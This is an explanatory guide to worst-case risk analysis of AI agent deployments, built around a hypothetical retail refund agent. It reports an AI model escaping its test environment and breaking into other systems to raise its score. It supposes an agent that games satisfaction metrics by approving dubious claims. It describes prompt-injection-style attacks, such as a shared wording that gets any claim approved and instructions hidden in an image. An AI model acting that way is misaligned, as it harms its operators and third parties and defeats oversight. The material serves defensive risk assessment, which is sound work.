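# Structured worst-case analysis of AI deployments

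## How worst-case analysis differs from ordinary risk assessment

Structured worst-case analysis is a way of examining an AI system before it is deployed. Analysts list the outcomes they could not accept, look for ways those outcomes could come about, and leave estimating how probable each one is until later. Most of the methods come from older fields such as weapons manufacture, nuclear power and computer security, and AI developers have been slow to adopt them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observed that structured techniques for judging risks that have not yet occurred, long used in nuclear safety and aircraft flight control, were "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". More than a year later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, still found no consensus on best practice.

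The analysis covers AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. An analyst examines a deployment, meaning a particular AI system in use for a particular purpose, along with the people, software and permissions around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the analysis has to be this broad because hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge whether software is safe without knowing where it will run. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

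In a hypothetical example, an online retailer uses an AI agent, the refund agent, to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether to grant a refund, and issues any payment. It handles 5,000 requests a day, can pay refunds of up to £200 without approval, and has read access to 400,000 customer records. Staff review 2% of cases, about 100, the next day.

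### Losses, hazards and the worst credible case

A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. The retailer would count a large payout to fraudsters as a loss, and its customers would count the theft of their home addresses as one. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. For example, it is a hazard for the refund agent to have one customer's record open while it writes to another customer, even though on most days this harms no one.

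*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, makes the same distinction between losses and hazards, and ranks designs in which the hazard never exists above those that only control it. The distinction matters in practice because the retailer cannot control who writes to its refund agent, but it can decide which records the agent has open.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "hazard", "risk" and "confidence" change meaning from one community to the next. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines a hazard more loosely, as the source of a risk. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, a paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that careless use of established safety terms can mislead people about which requirements an AI system has met.

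Worst-case analysis depends on judging severity (how bad an outcome is) separately from likelihood (how probable it is). It also needs a limit on what counts as a worst case, because anyone can imagine an extreme outcome, such as the refund agent bringing down the national payments network. The worst credible case is the worst outcome for which someone can state a specific causal route. For the refund agent, one candidate is that fraudsters share a wording that reliably gets it to approve any claim. At the usual volume of 5,000 requests and £200 per refund, that could cost £1 million before a reviewer opens the first case. The loss could be higher still, because the description above includes nothing that would stop someone from sending 50,000 requests.

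### Severity multiplied by likelihood

Ordinary risk assessment brings the two judgements together early. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, follow the international standard ISO 31000, under which an assessor identifies risks, analyses them and then evaluates whether they are acceptable. A related standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest combination is a product:

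expected loss = likelihood × severity

A risk matrix does much the same with coarse categories. The UK's National Risk Register, for instance, plots impact against likelihood so that officials can compare a pandemic with a cyber attack. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* uses the public sector's standard cycle to identify and assess, treat, monitor and report AI risks.

Suppose the retailer does this for two outcomes, using invented figures. In the first, the refund agent wrongly pays 1% of requests, at an average of £30 each. That is 50 payments and £1,500 a day, or about £550,000 a year. In the second, all 400,000 records are stolen, which would cost £20 million at £50 a record. If the assessor puts the chance of the theft at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is £20,000 a year, and the theft ranks far below the wrong refunds. At 1 in 10, the expected loss is £2 million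 a year, and the theft ranks far above them. The expected losses are equal at about 1 in 37. Nobody at the retailer can know whether the true chance is above or below that, so the ranking depends on a guess.

An analyst working from the worst case would assume that 400,000 records had been stolen, then ask how a thief could have got them and what would limit the damage. The agent can access all of those records, although a refund request concerns only one customer. If engineers change the database so that it releases only the record of the customer who has logged in, a thief needs a separate stolen login for each record. This makes the worst credible theft through the agent far smaller, and no one has had to estimate a probability. The restriction has to be in the database because one of the routes under examination is the agent ignoring its instructions, so telling it to open only one record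 would offer little protection. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general case for such external "guards", which are relatively simple mechanisms that check or restrain a component whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict.

Estimating the cost of something that has not happened has precedent. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

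Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale of uncertainty analysis that the risk scholar Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published in 1996. At level 0 the analyst has only named the hazard. Level 1 gives the maximum possible damage and level 2 a plausible upper bound. Level 3 gives a single best estimate, level 4 a full probability curve, and level 5 a family of curves that shows how far the sources disagree. Worst-case analysis covers levels 1 and 2, but Touzet and colleagues want high-stakes decisions about AI to rest on the higher levels. Their position has merit, because a retailer with £50,000 to spend on safeguards cannot tell from severity alone whether to spend it on the theft or on the wrong refunds. But on present evidence, a level 3 estimate of the probability of the theft would be a guess between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, and a single number would hide that uncertainty.

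Bloomfield and Rushby raise a different objection. They want companies and governments to study representative risks as well as the worst ones, because a minor harm can become intolerable when AI repeats it on a vast scale. A team looking only for catastrophes would miss harms of this kind, such as the refund agent's small mistakes, which add up to £550,000 a year.

Established industries use both worst-case analysis and ordinary risk assessment. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of everything else. Some tools fall between the two approaches. Koessler and Schuett, for example, describe a version of the risk matrix that plots consequence against the system's vulnerability instead of likelihood. Worst-case analysis is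 best understood as a change in the order of work. Analysts still consider likelihood, but they dismiss an outcome as unlikely only after examining how it could happen.

### Where the methods come from

The oldest strand is reliability engineering. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* traces FMEA to a 1949 US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, and reports that Ford brought it to the car industry in the mid-1970s. Engineers using FMEA work from the bottom up, listing the ways each part of a system can fail and then following the effects through the rest of the system. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced two earlier standards, from 1974 and 1977. "Criticality" in its title refers to ranking the failures. A method built for hardware fits AI imperfectly. Koessler and Schuett left hardware reliability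 techniques out of their selection for AI companies, but said these might become more relevant later.

The idea of designing for a stated worst event comes from nuclear engineering. Since no one can list everything that might strike a reactor, engineers choose what Bloomfield and Rushby call "design basis events" that the plant must withstand, such as the heaviest projectile that could hit the building or the largest credible tsunami. The method's weakness is that it depends on judging what is credible, which Bloomfield and Rushby concede is hard. They also doubt that anyone could easily list a set of such events that covers AI adequately. They keep a separate category for events beyond the design basis, including dangers that engineers knew about but dismissed as not credible.

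The most influential example of ordinary risk assessment also comes from the nuclear industry. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes, together with event trees, which work forwards from a triggering event.

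Work on computer security extended risk assessment to deliberate attacks. In threat modelling, as Touzet and colleagues define it, the path from hazard to harm usually includes an adversary who intends the harm, although some authors use the term more widely. Methods such as STRIDE and PASTA break an attacker's behaviour into steps that an analyst can assess. Jackson and colleagues also see a gap in these frameworks, because the designers assumed human attackers with fairly stable habits and did not allow for an AI system being the threat itself.

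### Why AI agents strain ordinary assessment

A motor insurer can estimate the chance of a crash because it has records of millions of drivers. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. Touzet and colleagues identify the lack of historical data as an immediate obstacle to quantifying AI risk. Databases of AI incidents help in checking an analysis, but the experts Jackson and colleagues convened worried about reporting biases in them. These records also go out of date quickly. When a retailer replaces the model inside its refund agent, the old model's error rate is weak evidence about the new one's.

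AI behaviour is also harder to predict than that of conventional machinery. Jackson and colleagues write that classical probabilistic assessment assumes engineers can broadly identify the failure modes in advance. A refund rule in conventional code meets that condition, because a tester can try £200 and £200.01 and be fairly sure how the rule treats other amounts. The refund agent reads free text, and a customer can phrase the same dubious claim in more ways than anyone could test. Engineers did not assemble the underlying model from parts with known functions, and Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing it in a laboratory will show with certainty how it behaves elsewhere. Language models can also fail in ways that conceal the error. A wrongly approved refund may come with a fluent, plausible justification, which makes the mistake harder to spot for a reviewer who sees one case in fifty.

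A human refund clerk may have the same permission to read customer records as an AI agent, but the clerk reads slowly, stops work in the evening, and would probably notice being asked for ten thousand addresses. An agent has no such limits unless someone builds them in.

Worst-case analysis has its clearest advantage with this last difficulty. An analyst can't be certain how the refund agent will behave, but can read its permissions to see what it is able to do. The advantage is smaller when the analyst has to identify the ways a loss could happen, because someone who cannot list an agent's failure modes to assign them probabilities cannot list them all to find the worst case either. Starting from outcomes helps somewhat, because a refund agent can cause only a limited range of losses, however many ways there are to cause them. For a general-purpose model with no fixed use, even the list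 of losses may remain incomplete.

### The catastrophising step and the adversarial phase

Worst-case analysis has two parts with no real counterpart in ordinary risk assessment. One is the catastrophising step, in which people list the worst outcomes of a deployment without discounting any for low likelihood. The label is informal, and no published AI risk framework appears to have a phase of that name. In psychology, the word describes a thinking error. *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire* divides this error into overestimating how likely a disaster is and overestimating how bad an outcome is, which often occur together. AI writers also use the word for a fault, as FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* does in describing forecasts by agents built on Claude Opus 4.6.

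Because nobody estimates likelihood at this step, the team can't overestimate it, but they can still overestimate severity. A team caught up in the discussion can easily start describing a nuisance as a catastrophe.

The practice is already established under plainer names. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, recommends "worst case testing" to find risks that normal operation would not reveal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company whose safety framework starts with a set of catastrophic outcomes and then develops threat scenarios for each. The evaluation gave that company only 50% for its published risk models and asked for more detail on the causal pathways. Those pathways are central to the method, because an outcome without one is still only an imaginable case.

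In the adversarial phase, the team assumes that someone or something is trying to cause a bad outcome and looks for ways it could succeed. For the refund agent, the adversary could be a fraud ring, a dishonest employee, or the agent itself if its behaviour has gone wrong. Three safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will rarely fail together by accident, but an adversary will look for situations in which they do, so the team can't dismiss a joint failure as far-fetched. Adversaries also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker's first 100 failures shape the 101st attempt, so a calculation that treats every attempt as independent would underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

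The team first lists the possible losses, then looks for ways to cause them, as an adversary would. It examines the deployment part by part with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), then examines its commands and feedback with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents as an attempt to fill gaps left by FMEA and similar techniques. The team first considers likelihood when it scores failures in FMEA, but likelihood matters most at the end, when someone decides whether to deploy the system and within what limits.

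## Listing the worst outcomes a deployment could cause

When asked for the worst thing an AI system could do, people often name the last disaster they read about. To avoid this, a team doing the catastrophising step first defines what the deployment includes, who could be harmed, what the system can access, and what it is allowed to do. The team then lists the worst outcomes, ignoring how likely they are, and keeps those for which someone can explain how the deployment could cause them.

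### The boundary and the people affected

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes that developers write an operational design domain for AI systems in general. The term comes from self-driving cars, whose makers use it for a description of the conditions in which the car is supposed to behave properly.

The refund agent's domain might be written requests in English about orders from the past year. Writing this down also shows the team where to look for bad outcomes, because some begin with a message the designers didn't anticipate. For example, a customer might write in Polish, or attach a photograph of a damaged parcel with instructions to the agent hidden in the image.

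The boundary must also include the agent's surroundings. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) deals with a much larger danger, AI systems that people can no longer control, but its method suits a retailer. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues judged that the science of measuring what a model can do and is inclined to do is too immature to base decisions on. They built their framework on three things outside the model: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

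Deployment context is the intended use and the environment in which the system runs. Apollo Research recommends first deciding whether the context is high-stakes, as it would be in critical national infrastructure or the military, and then checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems. A retailer's refund desk is not high-stakes in this sense, but its failures could still spread. If the stock system counts every refund as a returned item, a night of false refunds would inflate the stock records, and the shop would sell goods it does not have.

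Customers come first on the list of people who could be harmed. The 400,000 records probably also include people who never dealt with the retailer, such as gift recipients. Staff belong on the list too, because the reviewers who check 2% of cases may take the blame for what they miss.

The team should also ask who would suffer if the agent worked exactly as planned. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended, because intended behaviour can itself cause harm. Suppose the retailer tells the agent to be strict with people who claim often. The agent follows the rule and keeps refusing genuine claims from residents of a block of flats where thieves take parcels from the lobby.

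### What the agent can touch and what it may do

Stix and colleagues define a system's affordances as the resources and opportunities its environment gives it to affect the world. Permissions are its authorisations to use them. The refund agent's connection to the payment system is an affordance, and the £200 limit is a permission. For each affordance, Apollo Research recommends asking whether the task needs it, then considering every action it could enable and what harm each could do.

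| Affordance | Current permission | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Read any of 400,000 records | A thief obtains names, addresses and purchases in bulk |
| Payment system | Pay up to £200 per refund without approval | The agent pays £200 on every request |
| Messages to customers | Send without a prior check | The agent tells one person where another lives |
| Refund decisions | Refuse any claim without approval | Customers with genuine claims go unpaid and cannot reach a person |

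A table like this shows which limits are missing. The middle column has no limit on how many refunds the agent can pay in a day, and this matters more than the exact size of the £200 limit.

Apollo Research wants an agent's permissions cut to the minimum its task requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. The team should finish listing the worst outcomes under the agent's current permissions before it cuts any, because otherwise the list will describe the outcomes of a system that nobody has built.

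Permissions also change after launch. Apollo Research warns that future, highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. More ordinarily, a manager tired of approving claims might raise a refund agent's limit to £500, which would increase the most it could pay on a normal day's requests from £1 million to £2.5 million. The UK government advises teams to treat risk identification as continuous, and suggests reassessing when someone updates the underlying model. Teams have at least as much reason to reassess when permissions change.

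### Writing the outcomes down

The UK government tells teams to identify as many scenarios as they can, "however unlikely they may seem". Teams score the scenarios later, rating impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 5%, so a catastrophe with a 1 in 25 chance and one with a 1 in a million chance both get 5 × 1 = 5. A fairly minor problem that is almost certain to happen gets 2 × 5 = 10. If a team scored its ideas as they came up, it would have an excuse to drop both catastrophes immediately.

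Money is the easiest loss to list. In a single normal day, the refund agent could pay out the £1 million calculated earlier. On an ordinary weekday, staff would probably notice the next morning, when nearly all of the 100 or so cases they review turned out to be unjustified. If they took three days to notice, the loss would be £3 million.

The difference between £1 million and £3 million is entirely due to time. Stix and colleagues consider time separately. They drew 12 concrete loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works and classified each by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. More crudely, a retailer can write beside each outcome how long it could continue before anyone stopped it.

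This can change which outcomes look worst. Fraudsters who send only 50 false claims a day, at £200 each, would take £10,000 a day. A reviewer who checks 2% of cases would see about one of those claims a day, accompanied by a plausible story. If nobody spotted the pattern for a year, the retailer would lose £3.65 million, more than in the three-day flood.

Other losses can't be measured in pounds. Suppose a customer has moved house to escape a violent former partner. The former partner writes to the refund agent, posing as the customer, says that a parcel has not arrived, and asks where it was sent. The agent looks up the order and gives the new address. The customer may now be in mortal danger, but the retailer's accounts show nothing wrong because no money has moved. At the £50 a record used earlier to price a data theft, the exposure of this one address would be about the smallest item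 on the list.

The team should record a loss like this as a person being found by someone they were hiding from, not as a sum of money. An average price per record is reasonable for estimating the cost of a breach, but it doesn't show that a few people could be killed if their address leaked.

### Prompts for finding more outcomes

Working through the agent's affordances one by one identifies outcomes that follow directly from its tools. This method is less effective for outcomes that depend on how people behave around the agent, but several organisations have published prompts that help identify those.

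The UK government's toolkit has nine categories of risk, including fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress", which covers people's ability to challenge a decision. A retailer using this last category would consider the customer who has been wrongly refused and has nobody to appeal to. This outcome is easy to overlook because it produces no headlines and even saves the company money.

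A Principles into Practice prompt card for UK defence projects reads, "*If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, what is the worst ..." It lists six types of scenario: adversarial attacks, ethical failures, data poisoning, operational failures, misunderstandings between people and AI, and runaway AI. Operational failure is a useful type to consider for the refund agent. If the connection drops after a payment but before the confirmation, the agent might repeat the payment until the connection recovers.

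According to the card, an autonomous weapon may not be the worst case, because a senior commander who trusts a faulty recommendation could do far more harm than any single action by a weapon. Similarly, a retailer's refund agent might do more damage by calling customers dishonest than through the refunds it pays, if managers start closing those customers' accounts.

The card's question assumes a malfunction, so it would not lead a team to consider the residents of the block of flats, who suffer because the agent works as intended. The card also mixes causes with outcomes. Data poisoning (corrupting the data an AI system learns from), for example, is a cause, so the team still has to say what would happen to whom.

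Reid Blackman, who advises companies on AI ethics, suggests that they describe their "ethical nightmares" instead of relying on statements of their values. Nightmares can be specific. An engineer cannot do much with "we treat customers fairly", but can check a design against "for six months we refused more refunds to customers with foreign names". The exercise also brings in harms that occur when nothing malfunctions, so it complements the defence card well.

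Kristian Hammond, who directs CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, proposes three more prompts in *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*. Developers can look up past harms in collections such as the AI Incident Database. They can also change an assumption behind their product and see what follows. For example, the retailer might drop its assumption that most people who ask for refunds are honest. Finally, they can ask likely users to write scenarios, both good and bad. Hammond is impatient with companies that say they can't anticipate every outcome and then don't try to anticipate any.

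### The premortem

Simply asking people for the worst case may produce an estimate that is too optimistic. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer was 48.6 days, but the students actually took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than their worst-case estimate.

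The premortem tries to get round this by changing the question. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone works alone for a few minutes, writing down reasons for the failure, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. The leader then goes round the room, starting with the project manager, and each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

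Klein's main argument for the exercise is that it gives people permission to voice doubts, which they often keep to themselves during planning. In one session on software for military air-campaign planners, a man who had said nothing throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

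In Klein's procedure, the team assumes one outcome, a failed project, and lists possible causes. The catastrophising step needs a small change, because the team has to list different outcomes as well. The leader could announce that the retailer has switched off the refund agent and apologised publicly, without saying why, and ask everyone to write down what happened, who was hurt and what caused it.

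### What the premortem experiments measured

Klein supports the method with a single statistic. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and credits a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins notes in *The premortem*, people in that study who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

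The experiment therefore doesn't support the word "correctly". Someone who would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and all three additional ones could be wrong. More reasons are still useful in a step meant to produce a long list, but the figure doesn't measure coverage, the share of the real hazards that a team finds.

Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full premortem method in 2010. Collins reports that 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

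Lower confidence is welcome if people started out overconfident, as planners often do. But nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so the experiment could not show whose confidence was most accurate. The recovery in confidence is also a little worrying, because a team that has written a solution beside every problem may feel safer than it should when nobody has checked whether any of the solutions work.

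Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, got a similar result from 53 students, who considered a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a security breach. Confidence fell further among students who imagined that the plan had failed than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment found no statistically significant difference between the effects of individual and group premortems on confidence, but its 43 students were too few to rule out a modest difference.

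The best evidence on finding real risks comes from an experiment that Collins attributes to Gallop and Bischoff (2016). They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project, adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them.

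The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding "black swans", meaning serious, hard-to-predict problems that the planners of the real project had missed. This comes close to measuring coverage, because the researchers could check the teams' risks against a historical case. But the study used only one scenario, about a piece of military hardware, and the historical record contains only the problems that happened to occur.

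Experience from real projects supports the same conclusion, though less rigorously. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. The site had already credited the technique with greatly improving its teams' ability to identify risks. The review is weak evidence because the industry was assessing a practice it already favoured, but it is harder to dismiss than a classroom exercise because it covers real projects.

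*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so the effect may be weaker in a team. Still, a retailer's staff might well find it easier to write "criminals attacked us" than "we gave the agent every customer record because it was less work".

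*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people on ten teams through a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, but few teams scaled back their designs.

A premortem takes little effort, and the evidence is good enough to justify running one. But the evidence doesn't support the 30% claim as people usually quote it, or the assumption that a team will act on the results.

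### Events that nobody has imagined

Even a well-run premortem can only draw on what the team can think of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to describe this limit and push it back. They divide catastrophic events into observed events, which have happened, imagined events, which someone has described but which have not happened, and events that "God alone knows". For a retailer, a false claim that a parcel never arrived is an observed event, and fraudsters sharing a wording that always works on the refund agent is an imagined one. Nobody can give an example of the third kind, because describing such an event would make it an imagined one.

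In their model, events change category in only one direction. An unimagined event becomes imagined when someone writes a scenario about it, and an event becomes observed when it happens. If every event has some chance of happening, waiting long enough would reveal them all, but people would have to live through each one. Speculation is meant to reveal some of them sooner.

Carpenter and colleagues think that this has to come before any calculation. A simple insurance model adds up the losses from all the events in a period:

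X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the size of one loss. An insurer cannot estimate Z without some idea of what might go wrong, and AI has no catalogue of harms comparable to the one drug regulators have. Regulators already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so their main question about a new drug is how often it will cause such damage.

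People often fill the gap with past incidents. Carpenter and colleagues follow Nassim Taleb in calling this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record. Suppose the retailer's most expensive refund fraud cost £40,000, when human clerks handled every claim. The agent could cause a larger loss, because that figure partly reflects how quickly the clerks could work, and the agent can pay out the same amount on 200 requests. A team that relies only on incident databases risks the same mistake.

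Their remedy is to write detailed stories, modelled on one of the hypothetical terrorist attacks that US insurers have to price. In that scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. The wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The scenario is this detailed so that an insurer can look up which of its policies cover buildings and workers in that area, which it could hardly do if told only to consider "a terrorist attack in Atlanta".

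Carpenter and colleagues formally define such a story as a chain of events linked by the actions of people, machines or nature, each event with its relevant context. They also describe a stronger, counterfactual version, in which people or machines could have prevented the catastrophe by acting differently at particular earlier points. They propose that one group write the stories and a separate community of underwriters do the pricing.

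For the refund agent, a story might begin on the Saturday of a bank holiday weekend. Someone posts a paragraph on a fraud forum that gets the agent to approve any claim. By midnight the agent has paid £200 on each of 5,000 false claims, and it does the same on Sunday and Monday. By the time a reviewer opens the first case on Tuesday morning, the retailer has lost £3 million. Writing the story out shows several points at which the retailer could have changed the outcome, such as by capping the day's refunds or paying someone to review cases on Sunday.

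Many risk registers would instead list "the agent is exploited, causing financial and reputational damage", which is too vague to disagree with or act on. As a rough test, two people reading an outcome should agree on whether it had happened.

However, each added detail makes a story less probable but tends to make it more convincing. A fraud on a bank holiday weekend, for example, cannot be more likely than a fraud on any day of the year. The team should therefore treat the bank holiday story as one example of a large, fast fraud, and design a defence that also works on other days. Carpenter and colleagues do not say how much detail is enough. Their case for the method relies on a mathematical model that assumes participants record every imagined event fully and never forget one. Real teams lose documents and change staff, so they need to keep the list where the next team will find it.

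### Who writes the list

The people who built a system are poorly placed to notice what is missing from their own list of worst outcomes, even though they know the system best. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 study in which Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo gave hospitality managers a fault tree and asked how probable the various causes were. The researchers had removed six of the twelve causes from one branch. The managers should have added the probability of the missing six to the category "all other", but they added very little of it, despite knowing the industry.

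A list of outcomes has the same weakness, because a reader who sees twenty entries is unlikely to notice that another twenty are missing. Adding an "other" row will not help much. A better remedy is to have people with different knowledge write their own lists independently, and to compare the lists before anyone discusses them.

The UK government recommends a team that includes security staff, lawyers, experts in the business and end users, as well as engineers. For the refund agent, the most valuable person might be a clerk who used to handle refunds by hand and remembers callers trying to find a former partner. Engineers who have only seen the order database may think of an address only as delivery information. Customers should contribute too, including some who have had a claim refused.

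Even a mixed group can spend its whole session on the most gripping story, such as an agent that turns against its owner. It may then overlook an agent that wrongly refuses 50 people a day, which adds up to more than 18,000 refusals a year. The team can avoid this by asking two questions about every row in the table of affordances: what is the worst single thing that could happen here, and what is the worst thing that could happen every day without anyone noticing? Asking the second question would also have revealed the patient fraudsters.

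### Keeping the outcomes with a route

Finally, the team checks that each outcome has a causal route, meaning a sequence of events that leads from the deployment as it is to the loss. The route can be improbable, and one or two sentences are enough to describe it for now. For example, the former partner could get the customer's address if they know the customer's name and the agent is willing to repeat an address, so that outcome stays on the list.

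The collapse of the national payments network goes, because nobody on the team can say how refunds of up to £200 would cause it.

The theft of all 400,000 records is harder to judge, because the agent handles one request at a time. If a thief got one record from each request, at 5,000 requests a day, the theft would take 80 days, and somebody would probably notice. A much faster theft would need a way to make the agent release records in bulk, and the team may not know whether one exists. The team should keep the outcome on its list and mark the route to it as incomplete.

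A team that rejects an outcome because it can't think of a route to it may simply not know enough about computer security. The team should therefore put rejected outcomes on a second list, with the reason for each rejection, and give both lists to the people who will look for routes as an attacker would.

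## Looking for routes to those outcomes as an adversary would

In the adversarial phase, the team picks one outcome from the list and works backwards to what would have to be true for someone or something to cause it. For example, the route to stealing all 400,000 customer records is incomplete if nobody knows whether the agent can release records in bulk. An engineer can find out by checking how the database handles the agent's queries. If it returns only one record at a time, a thief needs 400,000 queries, and the team then asks what would stop someone from making that many.

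Looking for these routes is called threat modelling, and the team can do it on paper. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) prefers the term "risk pathway modeling", because "threat" suggests a hostile person and some AI risks don't involve one. The retailer can use either term as long as its analysis includes accidents. A fault that pays the same refund fifty times costs as much as a fraudster who arranges the same payments, and imagining that someone caused the fault deliberately is a good way to find it.

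The simplest written product is a list of misuse cases. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) defines a misuse case as a way that an adversary or an intended user could misuse a system, maliciously or by accident. It recommends noting whether each case is an attack on the system or a use of the system to attack someone else. A false claim for a missing parcel is an attack on the retailer. The violent former partner who asks for an address is using the retailer's agent against a third person, which a team that thought only about protecting the company could miss.

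### Describing the adversary

Barrett and colleagues count both outside attackers and ordinary users who do something harmful as adversaries. The AI system itself can also be an adversary. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reported that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into other companies' systems to improve its test score. A refund agent could work against its owner in a less dramatic way. If its developers trained it on customer satisfaction scores, it might have learned to approve dubious claims because approvals please customers.

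The team needs to state the adversary's goal, access, skill and budget, because changing any of them can change the conclusion. A scenario such as "a fraudster attacks the agent" is too vague to analyse.

The adversary's goal determines which safeguards matter. A limit on payments would frustrate a fraud ring that wants money, but it would make no difference to the former partner, who is after one address.

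An adversary's access determines which conditions they can create and which must already exist. A customer can only write to the agent and hope that nobody has limited its payments. A dishonest employee might be able to raise a payment limit or choose which cases the reviewers see.

Skill is harder to estimate because people share methods. An expert may need several weeks to find a wording that gets any claim approved, but anyone can then copy it from a forum. The team should therefore assume that attackers are as skilled as the best person likely to publish a method, even if most of the retailer's fraudsters are amateurs.

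An adversary's budget covers money, time and the number of accounts. Suppose the payment system refunds an order only once and never for more than its price. One person who wanted £1 million in false refunds would first have to place £1 million of orders, which rules out most criminals. Five thousand customers who had each already placed a £200 order could reach the same total without spending anything more. If the payment system will refund the same order repeatedly, a single £200 order may be enough.

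The analysis need only consider credible adversaries. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, a method for analysing attacks on AI agents, keep only those with a credible motive and a realistic way to reach the system. This applies the same test of credibility to adversaries that the worst credible case applies to outcomes. Credibility is hard to judge for a new kind of system. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that cybersecurity frameworks organise the observed behaviour of attackers, whereas a team assessing an unreleased model has to reason about people who have not yet acted.

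### A small attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram with the unwanted outcome at the top and the conditions for it underneath. Where conditions are joined by AND, the adversary needs all of them. Where they are joined by OR, any one will do. Here is a small tree for the refund agent:

- **The retailer loses more than £1 million to wrong refunds**
  - The agent pays more than 5,000 wrong refunds of up to £200, because
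    - customers share a wording that gets any claim approved, OR
    - a fault makes the agent repeat payments, OR
    - an employee loosens the refund rules, OR
    - the agent has learned to approve too much
  - AND no limit outside the model stops the payments, because
    - engineers never built one, OR
    - someone raised it or switched it off
  - AND nobody notices for a day or more, because
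    - the first review takes place the next day, OR
    - reviewers see the false claims and believe them

The retailer's description of the deployment mentions no limit on total payments, and staff don't look at any cases until the next day. The second condition is therefore true, and the third is true for the first day of any attack. Whether the retailer loses £1 million depends almost entirely on the first condition, which concerns the behaviour of a language model and is the one engineers are least able to predict.

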